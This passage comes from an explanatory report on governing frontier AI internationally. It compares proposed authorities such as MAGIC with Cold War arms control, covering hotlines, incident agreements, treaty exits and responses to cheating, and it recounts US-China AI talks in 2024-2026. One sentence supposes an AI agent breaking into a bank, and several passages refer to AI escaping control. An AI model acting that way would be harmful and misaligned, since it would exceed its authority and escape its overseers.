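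This was possible because the warning would have come early. The consultants estimated that a country which diverted the fuel from one of the permitted power reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs. An AI authority that had only days could not wait for a court and then a debate among governments. It might need the power to shut down chips remotely on its own judgement, which would bring it much closer to what Turchin and colleagues describe. So how much the authority has to resemble a government depends mainly on how fast a breakout can succeed.

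### The international bodies of 2026

No existing body has any of these powers. The UN scientific panel has 40 experts, who write an annual report but may not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly created the panel together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments and others, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons.

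In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to share AI with developing countries and align national rules. The United States has reason to distrust a body based in its rival's largest city, much as the Soviet Union distrusted a United Nations where the United States could count on most of the votes.

| Body | Its main power | What it can do if a country ignores it |
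|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (proposed) | Sole right to train the most advanced models | Members cut off the country's chips and chipmaking equipment |
| International compute organisation (proposed) | Control of most frontier compute | Deny it compute, while rivals may threaten sabotage |
| UN scientific panel | Publishes assessments | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings governments together to talk | Nothing |
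| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese-led) | Coordinates members and shares technology | Nothing beyond withholding cooperation |

The United States has objected even to the weak bodies. When the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI. Trump likewise rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen this November. China speaks much more warmly about global governance, but it has not offered to let an international body stop its own companies from training a model.

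### The danger of a monopoly

A world authority with the only superintelligence could become a tyranny that nobody else could resist. Its leaders might seize power, or the government of the country hosting it might take it over.

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that a race could also end with one winner, who would answer to a single government or to nobody, and that more projects mean more chances of an accident. If five projects race and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk is safer overall unless the chance that somebody uses it to seize power is above about 34%. These numbers are invented, and including the race's own risk of tyranny would raise the 34% threshold, but the argument depends on how the risk of an accident compares with the risk that somebody seizes power.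 Someone who thinks that power on this scale nearly always corrupts will prefer the race, or a halt.

A monopoly could also make a mistake and have no competitor to expose it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report said that the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium, so that a country could burn them in a reactor but could not easily make a bomb from them. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. An authority that relied on this claim would have leased dangerous material all over the world, believing it to be safe. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising research could slow it down, and suggest that MAGIC might instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction.

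Some people who want a cap on AI oppose any exemption for an international laboratory. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it is just as dangerous in a guarded building in Singapore as in a company's data centre. In June 2026 Miotti himself called for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. MAGIC's rule against making models more capable until researchers have proved them safe is meant to answer this objection. But the people judging the proof would work for the only institution allowed to continue, with careers and national prestige at stake.

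To restrain the authority, the consultants of 1946 wanted it to do only the work too dangerous to leave to anyone else, and to keep reviewing which work that was. A UN body would oversee the authority, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and the authority's staff would come from many countries. Forethought goes further for AI. It wants a project with a monopoly on AGI to include restraints that stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

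Oversight conflicts with secrecy. The consultants wanted every nation to be thoroughly informed about the authority's work, whereas most of MAGIC's members would have no access to its most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries makes the laboratory less secure. Members could send a few trusted inspectors on behalf of everyone, but the rest would have to rely on what the inspectors reported.

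The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto as well. The charter could let either country veto new training runs, but not the announcement or punishment of violations. Vetoing a training run would at worst cause delay, and the power to do so would protect each country if the authority fell under the other's influence. A veto over announcing or punishing violations would protect a country that broke the rules. Baruch and Gromyko never explored this distinction when they argued over the veto.

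## Opening talks between rivals and keeping an agreement alive

Baruch tried to settle everything about atomic energy in one treaty and got nothing. Some of the agreements that the superpowers later kept for longest were much smaller, and dealt with accidents rather than arsenals. For rivals who have barely begun to talk, the route to a lasting agreement has six steps:

1. Set up a channel for emergencies.
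2. Agree on what the important words mean.
3. Make parallel pledges, which either side can withdraw.
4. Put the obligations into a written text.
5. Decide how to respond to cheating.
6. Set terms for changing the agreement and for leaving it.

Governments sometimes skip a step or take two at once. On AI, the United States and China have announced the first step and discussed the second.

### The 1963 hotline

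In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in English. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker.

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, which was working ten weeks later. The memorandum's annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the machines at each end. The link used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films, partly because leaders are less likely to misunderstand a written message.

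The hotline was most useful when one side's forces did something that the other could misread. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were only going to investigate.

The hotline did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 in 1986. The hotline also did not make leaders honest with each other. In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and killed the head of its government. When Jimmy Carter used the hotline that month to protest against the invasion, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

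The 1963 memorandum also let each side decide what was worth a message. The two governments first promised in September 1971 to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise is a better model for an AI channel than the hotline, because it named the events that required a warning.

A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

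### The Incidents at Sea agreement

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* hit two Soviet ships in two days. The two governments signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships or obstructing a carrier launching aircraft. It also required agreed signals, several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and a yearly meeting of officers from both navies to review complaints.

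By American counts, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The agreement needed no inspectors because it forbade acts that the other crew could see. It also suited both navies, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. The officers kept their meetings dull and out of the newspapers, and continued them after the invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped.

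The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built, what they carried or where they sailed, and it did not cover submerged submarines. It also could not stop a deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet ships rammed two American ones in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed.

A similar agreement for autonomous weapons could forbid each side from flying armed drones within a set distance of the other's crewed ships and aircraft. Crews could check compliance without knowing what software the drones were running. The agreement would make an accidental war less likely, but it would not change the race in autonomous weapons.

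### Shared definitions and parallel pledges

Vague words can help a summit succeed. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi both welcomed "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase, which suited both. The same vagueness would be dangerous in an emergency. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might expect a warning within the hour, while Washington might consider it an ordinary crime.

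Governments can make parallel pledges quickly because no parliament has to approve them, but they can also abandon them quickly. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing without signing a treaty. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, announced that it would resume, and it tested a bomb on 1 September. Two months later it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States carried out small underground tests within weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing at close to its earlier scale until April 1962.

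Pledges worked better in 1991, when George H. W. Bush announced in September that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons and Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. Both countries took thousands of warheads out of service, although the United States could never check how fully the Russians had carried out their cuts. Gorbachev had survived a coup attempt before Bush's announcement and had his own reasons to want those weapons back in central storage.

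A mutual pledge to pause frontier training would resemble the 1958 nuclear test moratorium more than the 1991 nuclear arms reductions, because developers could collect chips and data during the pause and start a large run the day it ended. A pledge to give notice of large training runs, which MIRI put in the second of its six stages, would be a safer first step because neither side would lose much if the other broke it.

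### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this promise with Britain and France in 2022, but it was new for China.

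AI talks came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Diplomats and science officials had shaped the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators were now mainly in charge. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the trade negotiators were already meeting often and had a stable working relationship. It predicted that the AI talks would focus more on export controls as a result.

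On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and they agreed on an "incident line". Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, and suggested uncontrollable AI agents and criminal hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

Trump and Xi approved the incident channel and the dialogue in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it.

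The difference is mostly about Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". But a treaty that used "superintelligence" in Trump's sense would cover every chatbot.

The channel itself had a larger gap. Nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for it or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump did not want the talks to lead to limits. Before the summit he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

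On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue, in which he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent afterwards announced that they had reached an understanding on military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

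Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, a general could order an attack in the morning and let software choose every target until night.

Military talks have proceeded separately. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month about unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but officials in Washington disagree about it and progress has been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risks, among other subjects.

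Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI. The table separates what they have put in writing from what officials have only said.

| Subject | In writing | Only said | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Matching sentences in each government's account | | How far AI may be used in warning and planning |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Separate announcements | It is for serious incidents | Which incidents, how soon to report them, and who answers |
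| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Separate announcements, under different names | It will cover testing methods and the main dangers | A list of dangers, and what each side must share |
| Military accidents | A memorandum, unfinished | | Its final terms |
| Military use of AI, November 2026 | A general Chinese sentence about human control | No "major military operation" without a human | "Major", how much human involvement is enough, and how anyone would check |

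The 1963 hotline was working ten weeks after the agreement was signed. Ten weeks after the September summit, neither government had announced that the AI channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China and for shared reporting of incidents. Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* quotes her as saying that the two sides "need not agree on everything".

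Trump and Xi have another chance to work out the details at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will come, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A short list of incidents and a deadline for reporting them would be more useful than another general promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could write such scenarios together without revealing secrets about their models.

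Running the talks through the trade teams is convenient, but it exposes them to trade disputes. China threatened countermeasures over American chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China has often cancelled talks to show displeasure, including several military meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The Incidents at Sea meetings survived worse disputes partly because naval officers ran them. Engineers and duty officers could likewise run the AI channel.

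### How three arms treaties ended

Putting an agreement in writing makes it clearer who has broken it, but does not stop a government from leaving. Three of the main arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, ended in different ways.

| Treaty | Early warning | End | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM), 1972 | In 1999 an American law called for a national missile defence | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | Russia dropped an agreed ban on land-based missiles with several warheads |
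| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August | The United States tested a missile of a banned type 16 days later |
| New START, 2010 | Russia refused to resume inspections in August 2022 | Expired in February 2026 | No successor treaty was ready |

The ABM treaty allowed each side only a token defence against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in 2002 because he wanted defences against smaller countries and terrorists, who were outside it, not because Russia was cheating. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In 2018 he presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American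 withdrawal for them. The full harm from leaving therefore took sixteen years to appear, long after Bush had left office.

The INF treaty was strained both by cheating and by a missile buildup in a country outside it. NATO backed the American charge that a Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, but Russia denied it and accused the Americans of violations of their own. China, which had never joined, had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range, and some American officials wanted to match them whatever Russia did.

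New START was breaking down well before it expired, since inspections never resumed after the pandemic. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he blamed Western support for Ukraine but promised to stay within the limits on warheads. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but it never formally accepted.

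All three treaties gave about three years' warning or more. The useful signs were a law or budget for the forbidden activity, a refusal to admit inspectors, and complaints about a country outside the treaty. Formal notice came last, after the government had already decided to leave, as Japan had when it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval limits. An AI agreement might give less warning, because a frontier developer can go from a decision to a finished model in months.

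### Responding to cheating

The United States tried several ways to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF treaty. In 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile that it said violated the treaty. Congress also funded research on an American equivalent, and the treaty allowed such research. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations, and Russia did the same the next day. None of this worked, probably because Russia wanted its missile more than it feared an American one.

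An older dispute over a treaty violation ended better. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty and did not build an illegal radar of its own. It eventually refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union took the radar down. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, then agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. Gorbachev wanted the new treaty and was not attached to a radar his predecessors had ordered.

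| Response | When it is credible against a great power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The violator would lose something that it cannot soon make or buy elsewhere | It can retaliate |
| Suspending part of the agreement | The suspended part matters more to the violator | Suspending inspections leaves both sides guessing |
| Matching the breach | The injured side can catch up in time and would rather race than fall behind | The race starts again |
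| Withholding the next agreement | The violator wants that agreement | It can take years |

Sanctions have an extra problem in AI. The obvious penalty for China is to cut off advanced chips, but the United States already restricts them, so an agreement would first have to relax those controls to give China something to lose. China could retaliate by restricting minerals that American industry needs, such as gallium and germanium. That makes each side's threats less believable, though it also gives China a way to punish American cheating.

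Threatening to suspend an agreement is more credible than threatening to withdraw from it, because suspension does less harm to the side that carries it out and can be reversed. After Russia suspended New START, the United States stopped sending it data about American missiles and cancelled its inspectors' visas, but kept to the limits on warheads. The two countries could still have resumed the treaty, which a complete withdrawal would have ruled out. The parties to an AI agreement could suspend chip sales and shared research first, and inspections only as a last resort, because without inspections neither side would know whether the other had stopped cheating.

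A country can match a breach without anyone else's help, so matching is usually the most believable threat between great powers. But in AI it means resuming work that both sides had agreed was dangerous. In Gan's model, a leader who is frightened enough of the race will not carry out the threat. A smaller response might be more believable. If one side secretly trained a model above the cap, the agreement could allow the other a single training run of the same size, with inspectors present. That would remove the cheater's advantage without ending the cap, if inspectors discovered the violation within the response window.

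### Terms for change and exit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of eight sets of treaties. None of the treaties lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Some have an expiry date, but most of the terms concern how a single country can leave.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the country cite extraordinary events? |
|---|---|---|
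| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | No |
| NPT | Three months | Yes |
| START and New START | Six months and three months | Yes |
| ABM | Six months | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | One year | Yes |
| Paris climate agreement | One year, after the first three | No |
| Ozone treaties | One year, after the first four | No |

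The NPT requires three months' notice to withdraw, though Finke gives six. Having to cite extraordinary events has not stopped a determined government from leaving, because that government decides what counts as extraordinary. Many countries refused to recognise North Korea's exit from the NPT, but it built its bombs anyway. The nuclear prohibition treaty is stricter, and a country at war stays bound by it until the war ends. A similar rule could keep a government from leaving an AI agreement in the middle of a crisis, but five countries have left the mine treaty since 2025, which suggests that frightened governments would leave before the fighting started.

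Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an agreement that caps training compute. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could hold members back while the outsider trained its model. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites had longer notice periods.

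This reasoning treats the outsider as the main danger. If the main danger is a member that leaves, the others will want more time. An open withdrawal would be safer for them than a secret breakout, because they would know about it from the first day and could resume training as soon as the leaver did. But the leaver could have prepared quietly before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Keeping inspectors in its data centres until the last day and counting chips under construction as well as those in use would each reduce this advantage.

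If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under international law, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties consent or circumstances change fundamentally. Omitting the clause might discourage casual exits, but it would also discourage governments from joining. The US Senate would probably not approve a permanent limit on AI that no later president could legally leave.

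Deciding when to raise the limits is harder. Finke compares several possible conditions. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. A panel of experts could judge the evidence better, but governments may not accept its verdict.

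Finke would therefore postpone the decision. The cap would start at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on any cuts. Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast for governments to study it before restraining it.

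If the members still disagreed after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. An extension would need agreement, so a single government that wanted to race could refuse and let the cap expire. Keeping the cap in force until members agreed to lift it would prevent this, but a country that was behind could then block any increase to stop the leader from pulling ahead.

Members also need a way to tighten the limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that cut ozone-damaging chemicals, two-thirds of the parties can vote to speed up the cuts for everyone, provided they include most rich and most developing countries. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. They could instead agree at the start on a schedule that lowers the compute threshold every year as algorithms improve, and that can be stopped only if both governments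 consent.
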